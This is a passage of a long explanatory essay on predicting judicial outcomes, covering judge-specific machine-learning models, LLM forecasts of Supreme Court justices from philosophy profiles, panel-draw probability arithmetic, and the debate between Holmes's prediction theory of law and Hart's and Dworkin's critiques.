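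He scored the models with F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. For one judge, the specialist model predicted shared custody for nine children and was right about six, so its precision was 67 percent. The judge had actually ordered shared custody for seven children, and the model found six of them, so its recall was 86 percent. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 75 percent here. Zambrano calculated this score for each of the three outcomes and took the plain average. Shared custody therefore counts as much as living with the mother, although judges ordered it for only about one child in ten. A model that always predicted the mother would be right about two thirds of the time but would have a very low average F1.

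According to Zambrano, the best specialist models reached 92.85 percent, compared with 82.63 percent for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many training examples. The ten-point gap overstates what knowing the judge adds, because it is between the best of 13 specialists and a single general model. Even if the judges were all alike, some specialists would score well by luck.

His results for one type of model, the random forest, give a fairer picture. He ran it twice with different training settings. The averages in this table are calculated from his published scores:

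| F1 score, percent | General model | Average of 13 specialists | Lowest and highest specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 78.7 | 81.4 | 76.2 and 87.0 |
| Second run | 82.3 | 84.6 | 80.6 and 90.0 |

On average, the specialist models scored two or three points higher than the general model. The abstract describes them as consistently better, but four of them scored below the general model in the first run and two did in the second. The specialist models reached these scores with far fewer examples, which is some evidence that individual judges follow stable patterns.

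The test sets were also small for the specialists, each of which was tested on 62 to 165 rulings by its own judge, while the general model was tested on 2,376 rulings by other judges. The judge in the F1 example had the best specialist in both runs, and that model's score of 90 would have dropped by about three points if it had missed one more of the seven shared-custody rulings. Some judges may also have had easier cases. Testing the specialist and the general model on the same judge's cases is a cleaner comparison. Zambrano also ran tests across judges, and he reports that the patterns his specialists learned did not carry over from one judge to another.

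Even if the specialist models clearly beat the general model on the same cases, that would not prove that the judge made the difference. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single court, so a specialist model could be learning local customs or the typical problems of local families. A general model that knew the name of the court might do as well. This distinction would matter little to a lawyer who only wants a good forecast, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the judge's identity decides the outcome.

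Two other studies that Zambrano reviews have similar difficulties. In 2020, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling did the reverse of the ablation, predicting outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights from the judges' surnames alone, and were right 65 percent of the time. But a judge from the country being sued normally sits on the case, so the surnames also reveal which government is the defendant. The surnames may have helped partly because some governments lose more often than others.

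Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that a judge's identity was among the strongest predictors of asylum decisions. They also found that vulnerable applicants went disproportionately to judges who rarely granted asylum, so a judge's identity also gave information about the applicants. This overlap is less of a problem in the US courts of appeals, where assignment is close to random.

### A justice's profile without the name

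Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing ablation in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* They gave ten language models the facts of a Supreme Court case and its main legal question, and asked how a particular justice would answer. The models received either no information about the justice or a profile of her legal philosophy without her name.

The profile has 14 dimensions, each with two opposing positions. They include whether judges should follow a statute's text or its purpose, whether they should defer to the government, and whether the meaning of the Constitution is fixed. A language model reads the justice's earlier opinions and scores each one −1, 0 or +1 on every dimension, and the profile averages the nonzero scores for each dimension. If favouring the text is scored −1, a justice who favoured the text in eight opinions and the purpose in two would have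 an average of −0.6 on that dimension.

The test used 110 cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent, and the models had to predict the answer in both. Without a profile, they received the same material for both justices, who had reached opposite answers, so their accuracy had to average 50 percent. With the profile, average accuracy rose to 61.7 percent. The gain ranged from 1.5 points for the weakest model to 21.2 for the strongest.

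| Percentage of correct answers | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the Court's opinion | 90.9 | 82.9 |
| Authors of the dissent | 9.1 | 40.6 |
| All | 50.0 | 61.7 |

The design isolates information about the justice but makes it look more valuable than it would be in practice. Half of the justices in the test are dissenters, compared with a third in a 6–3 decision. If the rates in the table applied to all nine justices, the profile would raise accuracy in a 6–3 case from about 64 to 69 percent. In an 8–1 case it would lower accuracy from about 82 to 78 percent, because the models would wrongly predict dissents from too many members of the majority.

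The Court had already decided all the cases, and the models' training data probably covered many of them. Zheng and colleagues think this is why the models gave the Court's own answer about 91 percent of the time when they had no profile. The training data would not contain the outcome of an open case, so a judge-blind forecast would be less accurate, and a profile might help more or less than it did here. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have identified some justices from their profiles.

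### Politics and legal method

A judge's appointing party mostly measures her politics, whereas a profile that records whether she sticks to the text of a statute measures her legal method. Politics and method often go together, since many conservative judges favour the text and many liberal judges give more weight to purpose. A forecaster learns most about their separate value from cases where they conflict.

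Two of the errors that Stiglitz discusses may be examples. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court held that a law against false statements does not cover statements that are merely misleading. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote against the defendant, probably because they are usually sceptical of criminal defendants' claims. Both voted for him, and Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the statute's text outweighed that scepticism.

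The second error may have been the opposite one, giving too much weight to method and too little to politics. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law requiring websites with sexually explicit material to check visitors' ages. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote against the law, perhaps because they have often used the First Amendment to reject regulation. They voted to uphold it, the outcome conservatives favoured. With hindsight, one can explain almost any wrong prediction as giving too much weight to politics or to method, so these cases illustrate the difference but don't show how often it matters.

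The model's accuracy for individual justices also fits poorly with a purely political account. If ideology alone decided votes, the justices at the two ideological ends of the Court should be the easiest to predict. The model correctly predicted 86 percent of Sotomayor's and Jackson's votes, but only 67 percent of Alito's and 70 percent of Thomas's. With about 56 votes per justice, some of this difference could be chance. Stiglitz suggests that the liberals' votes may be easier to forecast because they are a permanent minority and many of the Court's hard cases divide the conservatives.

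Zheng and colleagues tested the role of politics with another ablation. One of their 14 dimensions is whether a justice leans towards modern American conservatism or liberalism. In the profile version that gives more weight to recent opinions, all 14 dimensions together raised accuracy by 11.9 points. Without the political dimension, the gain was 10.1 points, so the explicit label added 1.8 points to what the other 13 provided.

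Politics may still matter more than this result suggests. The profile also includes a justice's views on equality, government power and minority rights, which reveal much of her politics even without the label. Zheng and colleagues say that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate. The political dimension was also one of the hardest to score. Their three law-trained annotators agreed on it only 53 percent of the time, compared with more than 76 percent for text versus purpose. Poor measurement can make politics seem to add little to a forecast even if it is important.

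A payroll agent's forecast could depend on what it knows about the judge. If it knew only that a Republican president had appointed her, it would lean slightly towards the company. If it also knew that she follows a statute's ordinary meaning whatever the outcome, it would have to consider whether people would ordinarily call a compulsory face scan "work". That is closer to the question it would consider in a judge-blind forecast. This forecast would still be judge-weighted, because another judge might give more weight to the statute's purpose.

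### Judge profiles for sale, and a ban in France

American companies already sell information about individual judges, and Stiglitz cites the advertising of three. Lex Machina, owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis, says its analytics help lawyers predict outcomes and gain an edge over competitors. Pre/Dicta offers to help lawyers anticipate how litigation will end, and Trellis sells analytics on judges in state trial courts. Advertising is not evidence that the products work. A buyer would want to see how much less accurate each product is when only the judge's identity is removed from its data.

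In France, offering similar products could be a crime. Since March 2019, article L111-13 of the country's code on the organisation of the courts has restricted how people may reuse the names of judges and court clerks in published decisions. Zambrano summarises it as a ban on reusing this personal data with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros.

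The wording covers predictions as well as rankings, and the word "effect" means a developer could break the law without setting out to profile anyone. An AI agent that read French judgments and adjusted its forecast based on a named judge's record would be doing much of what the article describes.

There are good arguments for such a rule. Litigants who can afford profiles might steer their cases towards favourable judges, and people could pressure a judge whose record stands out. Crude comparisons can also be unfair. If one court hears more custody cases involving violence than another, its judges may look biased against fathers when they are only responding to the facts.

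The main argument against the rule is that it makes it harder for the public to find out whether judges treat like cases alike. Zambrano thinks better predictions could expose unstated patterns in custody decisions and might make the system feel less arbitrary to families. If judges do differ, as his specialist models indicate, both parents and courts have an interest in knowing it.

To stay within the law, Zambrano replaced each judge's name with an ordinary seven-letter French word. He also processed the parts of each judgment that contain names separately from the parts that contain outcomes, so he never linked a real name to a result. He could therefore study whether judges differ without revealing how any named judge rules. However, his paper lists the city and years of service for each of the 13 judges, so a local family lawyer might be able to guess who some of them are.

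## Forecasting before the judges are known

A judge's profile helps a forecaster only if they know which judges will hear the case. On payday, the payroll agent knows who the Sixth Circuit's judges are but not which of them will be on the panel, so the most it can do with their politics is average over the panels the court might draw.

### Averaging over the draw

If the panel could have anything from zero to three Democratic appointees, the forecast is

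F = s₀r₀ + s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃

where sₖ is the chance of drawing a panel with k Democratic appointees and rₖ is the chance that such a panel rules the act unlawful.

Suppose a circuit has 12 judges, seven appointed by Republicans and five by Democrats, and any three are equally likely to sit together. There are 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 possible panels. Of these, 35 have three Republican appointees. Two Republican appointees can be chosen in 21 ways, and each pair can sit with any of the five Democratic appointees, which gives 105 DRR panels. The same method gives the counts for the other panel types. The rates in the last column are invented.

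| Panel | Number of panels, 7 R and 5 D | Number of panels, 5 R and 7 D | Chance of ruling for the worker, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| DRR | 105 | 70 | 45 |
| DDR | 70 | 105 | 60 |
| DDD | 10 | 35 | 75 |

The forecast is 49.5 percent if most of the circuit's judges are Republican appointees and 56.5 percent if most are Democratic appointees. The panel draw can change the worker's chances by 40 points, from 35 to 75 percent, but reversing the circuit's majority changes the forecast by only 7 points.

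The second number is so much smaller because reversing the majority changes the typical panel very little. A panel from the first circuit has 1.25 Democratic appointees on average, and a panel from the second has 1.75. The difference is half a judge, or a sixth of the distance between RRR and DDD, so the forecast moves by roughly a sixth of the gap between those panels. The same holds for rates that researchers have measured:

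| Rates used | Gap between RRR and DDD, points | Change in forecast when the majority reverses, points |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 40 | 7 |
| Sunstein and colleagues, average of 13 contested subjects | 27 | 5 |
| Cohen, all appeals between unequal parties | 7.1 | 1.2 |

The last row uses Cohen's average estimates. Her draft also gives separate figures for civil suits between individuals and institutions, the category that includes the face scan case. With those figures, reversing the majority raises the weaker party's chance from about 26.0 to 27.6 percent. Even in immigration appeals, where she found the largest effect relative to the usual success rate, the forecast would move by only about 2 percentage points.

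These are averages over mostly routine appeals, and the rates for an unsettled question should probably be further apart. But they would have to be very far apart for a 7–5 majority to change the agent's forecast much. If RRR panels always ruled for the company, DDD panels always ruled for the worker, and the rates for mixed panels were evenly spaced in between, reversing the majority would move the forecast by about 17 points.

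A judge-blind forecast still partly reflects the judges' influence, because it learns from past decisions by panels of all four kinds. In Cohen's data, about 20 percent of cases had an RRR panel, 40 percent DRR, 30 percent DDR and 10 percent DDD. With the invented rates, that mixture gives a forecast of 50.5 percent. Learning that the case will go to the 7–5 circuit lowers the forecast by one percentage point.

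The example also assumes that a DDR panel behaves the same way in every circuit. *Comparing Circuits* gives reasons to doubt this, such as the different precedents and legal cultures that circuits may develop. A careful forecaster would estimate the four rates from the circuit's own decisions on the subject if there were enough of them, but for a new question there usually won't be.

### Judges the formula leaves out

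Judges who are not among the 12 on the court's list of active judges might also sit. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, counted more than 775 judges on over 10,000 panels in the 12 regional circuits between 2008 and 2013. The country had only 179 active appellate judgeships, even including the Federal Circuit's. The other judges on those panels were senior judges, district judges filling in, and a few visitors from courts such as the Court of International Trade.

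Senior judges can differ politically from their active colleagues, because earlier presidents appointed them. In 2015, according to Cohen, Republican presidents had appointed 45 percent of active circuit judges but 63 percent of senior ones, or about 52 percent of both groups combined. Senior judges often hear fewer cases, so a forecaster should weight judges by how often they sit.

Suppose the 12-judge circuit also has four senior judges, three of them Republican appointees, who sit as often as everyone else. The court can now draw 560 panels from ten Republican and six Democratic appointees, and the forecast falls from 49.5 to 47.9 percent. About 70 percent of the panels have a majority of Republican appointees. National Law Review's *Ten Years of En Banc Decisions* (2025) reports about the same share for the Sixth Circuit, where Republican appointees have long been the majority.

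Judges may not be assigned to panels strictly at random. Chilton and Levy simulated more than a billion random panels from the judges who sat in each circuit each year, then checked whether Republican appointees were spread across the real panels in the same way. In several circuits they were not, and Chilton and Levy were about 97 percent confident that chance alone could not explain the overall result. They suspect ordinary scheduling constraints rather than any improper motive.

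Departures like these matter little to a forecast made before the draw. If a clerk in the 12-judge circuit avoided RRR panels altogether by swapping judges between panels, each swap would turn one RRR and one DDR panel into two DRR panels. The forecast would fall by less than a percentage point, to 48.75 percent, because every judge would still sit equally often.

Some scholars would go further and require at least one appointee of each party on every panel. Kastellec doubts this would change much, since most panels are already mixed. In the example, the rule would leave only DRR and DDR panels, so the draw could move the worker's chances by 15 points instead of 40. The forecast on payday would barely change, to 51 percent.

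Jordan (2009) notes in *Irregular Panels* that an authorised judge on a panel often becomes unavailable, and that courts have traditionally accepted the decision of the remaining judges.

After the panel rules, the full circuit may rehear the case, though it seldom does. The Fifth Circuit denied 163 of the 168 petitions for en banc rehearing it acted on in its 2021 term, and the Tenth Circuit has reheard about one case a year over the past decade. National Law Review found that the panel's political makeup helps predict which cases the full court takes in the Sixth Circuit. If the full 12-judge court reheard and reversed one in twenty of the rulings for workers from panels with a Democratic-appointed majority, the forecast would drop by about one point.

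The full court can also affect the law without a formal rehearing. About half the courts of appeals use what *Strategic Anticipation and En Banc Oversight Procedures* calls the informal en banc, in which a three-judge panel changes the circuit's precedent with the consent of the other judges. Formal and informal en banc both give more weight to the circuit's overall majority and less to which judges are drawn for the panel, so the full court's composition is somewhat more useful to the agent than the panel formula suggests.

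A vote to rehear a case can matter even if the full court never decides it, because the vote normally cancels the panel's ruling. *Vacatur Pending En Banc Review* describes *Gary B. v. Whitmer*, in which the full Sixth Circuit ordered rehearing in May 2020, six days after learning that the parties had settled. The order reopened the legal question for anyone who had relied on the panel's answer.

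The Supreme Court is easier to add, because all nine justices are known in advance. If q is the chance that the Court takes the case and S is the chance that it would rule for the worker, the forecast becomes

(1 − q)F + qS

If S is 30 percent and q is 1 percent, the 49.5 percent forecast falls by 0.2 points. If a disagreement between circuits raises q to 20 percent, the forecast falls by almost 4 points, a bigger change than most refinements to the panel draw would make. So if the Sixth Circuit seems likely to disagree with the imagined Ninth Circuit ruling on face scans, the agent has some reason to think about the justices, even though it knows nothing about the panel.

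### A court that changes while the case is pending

A worker who sues this year may not reach a panel for two years or more. By then some judges will have retired and others will have joined. The next table shows how the makeup of the 12-judge circuit changes the forecast, again with the invented rates:

| Republican appointees among 12 judges | Forecast, percent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40.2 |
| 8 | 46.3 |
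| 7 | 49.5 |
| 6 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 60.1 |
| 2 | 67.5 |

Near the middle of the table, each seat that passes from one party's appointee to the other's moves the forecast by about 3.5 points. If a single seat has a one in five chance of changing hands this way before the hearing, that chance moves the forecast by about 0.7 points. Many vacancies don't change the balance, since a president may replace a judge appointed by the same party, and some judges may time their retirement so that this happens.

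The changes can add up over a decade. According to Cohen, Republican appointees made up 69 percent of active circuit judges in 1990, 49 percent in 2000, 45 percent in 2015 and 55 percent in 2020. On a court of 12, the drop during the 1990s is roughly from eight Republican appointees to six, which would raise the forecast from 46.3 to 53.0 percent.

National shares can mislead about one court because vacancies come in clusters. Above the Law's *Comparing Recent Federal Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that Joe Biden appointed more judges to the Second Circuit than to any other circuit in 2021, and that the Ninth received the most in 2022. An agent working in Tennessee needs to know the Sixth Circuit's vacancies and guess who will be president when they are filled.

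A circuit's makeup helps a forecaster most at the ends of the table, where one party's appointees far outnumber the other's. With ten Republican appointees out of 12, more than half of all panels are RRR and none can be DDD. Kastellec found that in the first half of the twentieth century, long periods of one party holding the presidency often produced many unified panels. More frequent changes of president have since kept most panels mixed, though circuits still vary a great deal. An agent should check how lopsided its circuit is before deciding to ignore the judges' politics.

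### When the panel's names come out

Courts often plan their sittings six months or a year ahead, according to Chilton and Levy, but they tell the parties much later. Stiglitz compares the circuits' practices:

| Circuit | When the parties learn the panel |
|---|---|
| D.C. | About two months before argument |
| Eighth | About one month before |
| First, Second, Third, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth, Tenth, Eleventh | Generally one to two weeks before |
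| Fourth, Seventh, Federal | The morning of argument |

Most of these entries come from Hooper, Miletich and Levy's *Case Management Procedures in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, which the Federal Judicial Center published in 2011, so some may be out of date. If an appeal gets no oral argument, the parties may first see the judges' names on the decision.

In the face scan case, the Sixth Circuit would release the judges' names a week or two before argument. The company would have run the payroll long before then, and both sides would have filed their briefs. Knowing the panel can still help the parties decide whether to settle.

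The D.C. Circuit's practice offers some evidence on how much parties use this information. Harry Edwards, then the court's chief judge, explained the policy in a 1998 letter quoted by The Race to the Bottom, a law blog. The main reason was the parties' convenience, but the judges also thought that the "false assumption" that a panel's makeup predicts the outcome "might lead some parties to settle their claims to avoid certain panels". The judges were happy to have fewer cases, but they didn't know whether the policy had produced more settlements.

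In *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, Jordan (2007) found some signs that announcing panels early was working as intended, but the effect was "far from dramatic". This is weak evidence that Edwards was right about the panels, because an early announcement could fail to produce settlements even if the panel mattered a great deal.

Suppose the worker and the company both put her chances at 49.5 percent, then learn that they have drawn a DDD panel. If both now put her chances at 75 percent, the company should offer more, but their estimates are no closer together, because they already matched. The announcement might even discourage settlement, because cautious parties settle partly to avoid the risk of a bad draw, and that risk has now passed. Announcing the judges early helps most when the two sides had been guessing differently about the panel.

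Stiglitz suggests that courts could release judges' names earlier to encourage settlement, or later to make outcomes harder to forecast. They could also limit what anyone can learn about individual judges. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes one unsigned opinion and no dissents, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published no dissents until 1971. Without individual votes or signed opinions, a forecaster has little evidence of how a judge tends to rule, even if the court announces her name months in advance. Stiglitz acknowledges that removing dissents would be a dramatic step for American courts.

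### Courts where a filer can know the judge

Single-judge divisions are an important exception to this uncertainty. Many federal districts are split into geographical divisions, some of which have only one judge. Where the district's rules assign that judge all or nearly all of the division's cases, whoever files there also chooses the judge.

The best-known example is Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas, where almost every civil case has gone to Matthew Kacsmaryk, an appointee of Donald Trump. In November 2022, groups of doctors opposed to abortion sued there to overturn the federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. Kacsmaryk suspended the approval the following April. The Supreme Court put his order on hold two weeks later, and in June 2024 it ruled unanimously that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury required to sue.

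A filer who can choose a division with only one judge knows who will hear the case at the first stage, so the forecast doesn't need to average over a random draw. Suppose a district has eight judges, six of whom would grant a certain kind of order with a probability of 30 percent and two with a probability of 80 percent. Random assignment across the district gives the filer a 42.5 percent chance of getting the order. If one of the two more receptive judges sits alone in a division, filing there raises the chance to 80 percent. The filer can't choose the panel that hears any appeal, but an order that blocks a government policy can have large effects before the appeal is decided.

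In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, announced that districts should assign certain cases at random among all their judges. The policy covered civil suits that seek to block or compel a state or federal government action through an injunction or a declaratory judgment. Within days, the Conference clarified in guidance that the policy was not binding. A federal statute leaves case assignment to each district court, so the Conference could only recommend the change.

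The reaction split along party lines. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, and two colleagues wrote to chief judges urging them not to adopt the policy. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had already been pressing the Northern District of Texas, whose case assignments had attracted the most criticism, to assign cases more widely. At the end of March its chief judge, David Godbey, told Schumer that the district's judges had met and decided to change nothing. McConnell and Schumer each introduced a bill, but neither became law in that Congress, so the district could keep its assignments.

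Blackman (2025), in *Bilateral Judicial Reform*, would address the problem by taking most of these decisions away from a single judge. A district judge could still issue a temporary restraining order, but it would last no more than seven days and protect only the named parties. A request for a longer preliminary injunction against a state or the federal government would go to three randomly drawn judges, two of them circuit judges. The filer's odds would then follow something close to the panel formula from the start, and choosing a courthouse would help only by determining the region from which the judges are drawn.

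None of these reforms would cover the face-scan case, which is a private dispute over wages. Where the worker could sue, and whether she could know her judge beforehand, would depend on the ordinary rules about where a case may be brought and on how the district assigns its cases. Knowing the judge beforehand is most valuable to whoever chooses the court, which could include an AI agent filing suits for a client. The payroll agent doesn't choose the court, so it has to average over the possible first judges as well as the possible panels, unless every court where the worker might sue would send her case to the same judge.

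## Is the law simply what judges will do?

When a lawyer files in a one-judge division and raises her chance of an order from 42.5 to 80 percent, nobody has amended a statute or overruled a precedent. On one theory of law, she has still found a place where the law is better for her client. The argument is short:

1. The law on a question is what the courts will in fact decide.
2. What the courts will decide depends partly on which judges sit.
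3. So the law depends partly on which judges sit.

The voting studies support the second premise, although judges' votes depend only slightly on their politics in most appeals, and more when the question is contested or new. If the first premise is also true, a judge's politics become part of the law. The first premise is the prediction theory of law, usually traced to an 1897 lecture.

### The bad man's question

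In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes said that people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk facing the whole power of the state, which courts can use to enforce their judgments. Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts and later a Supreme Court justice, told his audience at Boston University's law school that the object of their study was therefore prediction. A lawyer keeps only the facts of a client's story that affect the prediction. She leaves out that the client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because a court would treat him the same way whatever he had on his head.

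Holmes asked the students to look at law as a bad man would, so as to separate it from morality. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He doesn't care whether the law comes from reason or from accepted axioms, but he wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do. Holmes said he largely agreed, and that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

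Holmes treated legal duties the same way, calling a duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer for doing or omitting something. On this view, the duty to keep a contract means that you must pay damages if you break it. The bad man sees little difference between a fine for doing something and a tax on doing it. If the call-centre manager were Holmes's bad man, he would ask how likely a court is to make the company pay for the four-minute face scan, and how much, rather than whether the scan is really work.

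One passage in Holmes leaves room for judges' parties, though he did not discuss them. He attacked the idea that judges reach their decisions by logic alone. He thought their reasoning rested on a judgment about competing policies, often an unconscious one, and that on some questions a decision can only express "the preference of a given body in a given time and place". Anyone trying to predict such a decision would want to know who is on the court. Unlike the client's white hat in Holmes's example, the party of the president who appointed a judge sometimes affects the court's decision.

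### From advice to a theory of law

The lecture can support two different claims. One is that lawyers should tell clients who want to stay out of trouble what the courts are likely to do. The other, which alone supplies the argument's first premise, is the theory that law consists only of court decisions and predictions of them. A lawyer can follow the advice and reject the theory, just as a tax adviser may tell a client that the authorities rarely check a certain deduction without believing that this makes the deduction lawful.

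Some of the American legal realists wrote as if the law were simply what judges will do. The realists were lawyers and scholars, most active in the 1920s and 1930s, who argued that judges often decide on grounds other than the rules they cite. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher who became this theory's best-known critic, collected some of their boldest slogans in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One is Karl Llewellyn's remark, which he later called unhappy, that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. Llewellyn also told students that rules matter so far as they help to predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings". John Chipman Gray, an earlier writer, held that statutes are only sources of law and become law when courts apply them.

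Jerome Frank went further in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He held that the law for a particular person is either a decision a court has already made about her situation or a guess about the decision it will make. On this view, until a court ruled on the worker's claim, there would be no actual law on her four minutes, only lawyers' opinions about what a judge would do.

Under Frank's version, the law depends on who sits. In the imagined circuit with seven Republican and five Democratic appointees, the worker's chance of winning is 49.5 percent before the panel is drawn and 75 percent once she has drawn three Democratic appointees. If the law is the prediction, the law on face scans changed when the clerk released the names, although nobody with authority to change it had done anything. A second worker with the same four minutes who draws three Republican appointees has a 35 percent chance,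 so on this view the law is different for her. Frank might have accepted this, since he thought certainty in law was largely a myth. Most lawyers would say that the two workers had the same claim and happened to draw different judges.

### Why a judge cannot just predict herself

Hart called the slogans "great exaggerations of some truths about law unduly neglected", but he noted that nobody finds it illuminating to define medicine as a prediction of what doctors will do. The slogans are also circular. Three people are a court only because legal rules give them the power to decide cases, so those rules can't themselves be predictions of what the court will do.

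The theory does worst when a judge tries to use it. Suppose a Sixth Circuit judge has to decide whether the face scan is work. If "the law requires pay" means "the court will order pay", she is asking how she and her colleagues will vote. She can't decide how to vote by predicting her own vote, because that vote depends on the answer she is looking for. She could predict her colleagues' votes, as judges sometimes have to predict what another court would hold, but her colleagues would face the same problem. In Hart's description, a judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as her guide and its breach as her reason, and it doesn't matter to her that people could have predicted the punishment.

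In a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart concludes that the prediction theory can apply at best to statements by private people and their advisers. Its defenders could accept this limit and say that law is a prediction for clients and something else for judges. But that something else has the better claim to be called law, because judges act on it and clients are trying to predict it. The predictions also can't be any good without it. If every judge only forecast other judges, there would be no reasoning to forecast. Stiglitz, who opens his forecasting article with Holmes's bad man, warns that relying too heavily on predictions could displace authoritative judicial reasoning.

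### Rules as reasons

Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* describes an observer who watches a busy street until he learns that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. He can predict the traffic well, but to him the light is only a sign that it will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. For the drivers, the red light is also a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart calls the drivers' view internal and the observer's external. The bad man takes something close to the external view. Hart agrees that real societies contain people like him, but objects that the prediction theory leaves out everyone else, including a payroll clerk who pays for working time because the statute requires it.

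A person can have a legal duty even when he is certain not to be punished for breaching it. Hart imagines a man who has a duty to report for military service but has bribed the police or the court, so there is no chance he will suffer for disobeying. If a duty were only a prediction of suffering, it would be contradictory to say that this man has one, but nobody finds it contradictory. Similarly, a company that pays $6 an hour to staff who are too frightened to sue is breaking the minimum wage law, even if no court will ever hear about it.

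Revising the theory to say that the law is what courts would do if somebody brought the case solves the problem of the frightened staff but not that of the bribed judge. The theory must also specify that the judge is honest and sober and has read the statute. The law is then whatever a judge who does her job properly would decide. But doing that job properly includes applying the law, which the theory was meant to explain.

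The repairs also complicate the argument about judges' politics. A prediction of what courts will do takes both bribes and party loyalty into account. If the theory excludes bribes because they have nothing to do with the law, someone has to decide whether it should also exclude a judge's party loyalty.

### The scorer's last word

The prediction theory looks strongest at the Supreme Court. If the justices hold that face scans are not work, a lawyer who says they were wrong still can't get workers paid for that time. The law can therefore seem to be whatever the justices say it is.

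Hart answers by comparing law to a game whose players at first keep score themselves. They apply the scoring rule and mostly agree, and later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, but the scoring rule hasn't changed, and he has a duty to apply it. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but recording it was still a mistake. A player who keeps her own tally is also applying the rule, not predicting the scorer's rulings, so his error doesn't show that her tally is wrong.

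Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The players' statements about the score could then only be predictions, and the scorer could never make a mistake. So the prediction theory would be true of a legal system in which judges could decide however they liked.

Whether American courts play scorer's discretion is partly an empirical question, because Hart accepts that cricket can turn into that game. A few bad rulings don't change the game, but if the scorer departs from the rule often enough, or openly rejects it, the players are no longer playing cricket. Studies of appeals courts don't show anything close to this. By Cohen's average estimate, replacing three Republican appointees with three Democratic ones changes about 7 results in 100, and the circuits in Taboni's data gave the same answer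 to 65 percent of questions that no precedent governed. The Supreme Court's most divisive cases fit scorer's discretion better, but the justices choose their cases largely because the law in them is unclear.

Accurate forecasts would not show whether the law is simply what judges will do. A scorer who always favours the home team is easy to predict and often wrong. Hart himself remarks that the game of "scorer's discretion" might be fun to play if the scorer used his discretion with some regularity. Stiglitz suggests that judges may govern by discretion in the fields where his model predicts badly, though he allows for other explanations. But predictions can also be accurate because of the justices' politics, as with his June cases.

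Hart nevertheless accepted that rules do not settle every case. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart says that rules have an "open texture" at such points, and that the judge must choose. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses, he accepted that judges have discretion and denied only that it turns judging into scorer's discretion. He argued that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." He thought many sceptics were disappointed absolutists, who had concluded that there are no rules because they found that rules have exceptions nobody can list in advance.

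### What judges disagree about

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought Hart had conceded too much. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he looked at how judges argue when they disagree. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which New York's highest court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The majority refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. The dissent would have applied the statute as written.

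Both sides knew the facts and the text, and both claimed to be stating the law as it already stood. If the law were only what the court was going to do, the dissenting judge would have been making a forecast he knew was wrong, since he already knew how his colleagues were voting. He must have disagreed with them about something other than how the court would rule. The same is true of any Sixth Circuit judge who dissents, and it counts against the prediction theory whether or not one accepts the rest of Dworkin's view.

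The rest of Dworkin's view is much more controversial. He held that the judges in *Riggs* were disagreeing about what makes a claim about the law true, rather than filling a gap in the law. He thought the right answer was the one that fits past legal practice and shows it in its best moral light. On this view, nearly every hard case has a right answer, even if nobody can prove what it is.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who defends the realists, replied in 2009 that Dworkin takes judges too much at their word. Judges may sincerely believe there is an answer to find when there isn't one. Or they may be changing the law while presenting the change as a discovery, perhaps without admitting it to themselves.

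The voting studies give Leiter some support. If judges were all looking for an answer that already existed, we might not expect their answers to vary with the party of the president who appointed them. But Dworkin thought that interpreting the law draws on a judge's political convictions, so he would have expected some division along political lines. Voters also divide by party over whether the death penalty is just, and their disagreement doesn't show that the question has no answer.

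### What Holmes and the realists may have meant

Holmes's defenders say that Hart was objecting to a theory Holmes never held. *Holmes on Law and Morality* describes the bad man as a heuristic Holmes gave students for separating law from morality and social convention. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish, and that reading later positivists and realists into the lecture distorts it.

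Much of the lecture fits the milder reading. Holmes asked his audience to be indifferent to other things only "for the moment", and he called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". If he was offering a practical test, the bribed court is no objection to it. A lawyer who told the briber that he was safe from punishment would be forecasting accurately, without having to say that he had no duty to serve. The phrase "nothing but a prediction" is harder to read as a study aid, and Luban himself finds fallacies in the reasoning. Holmes probably moved between the advice and the theory without caring much about the difference.

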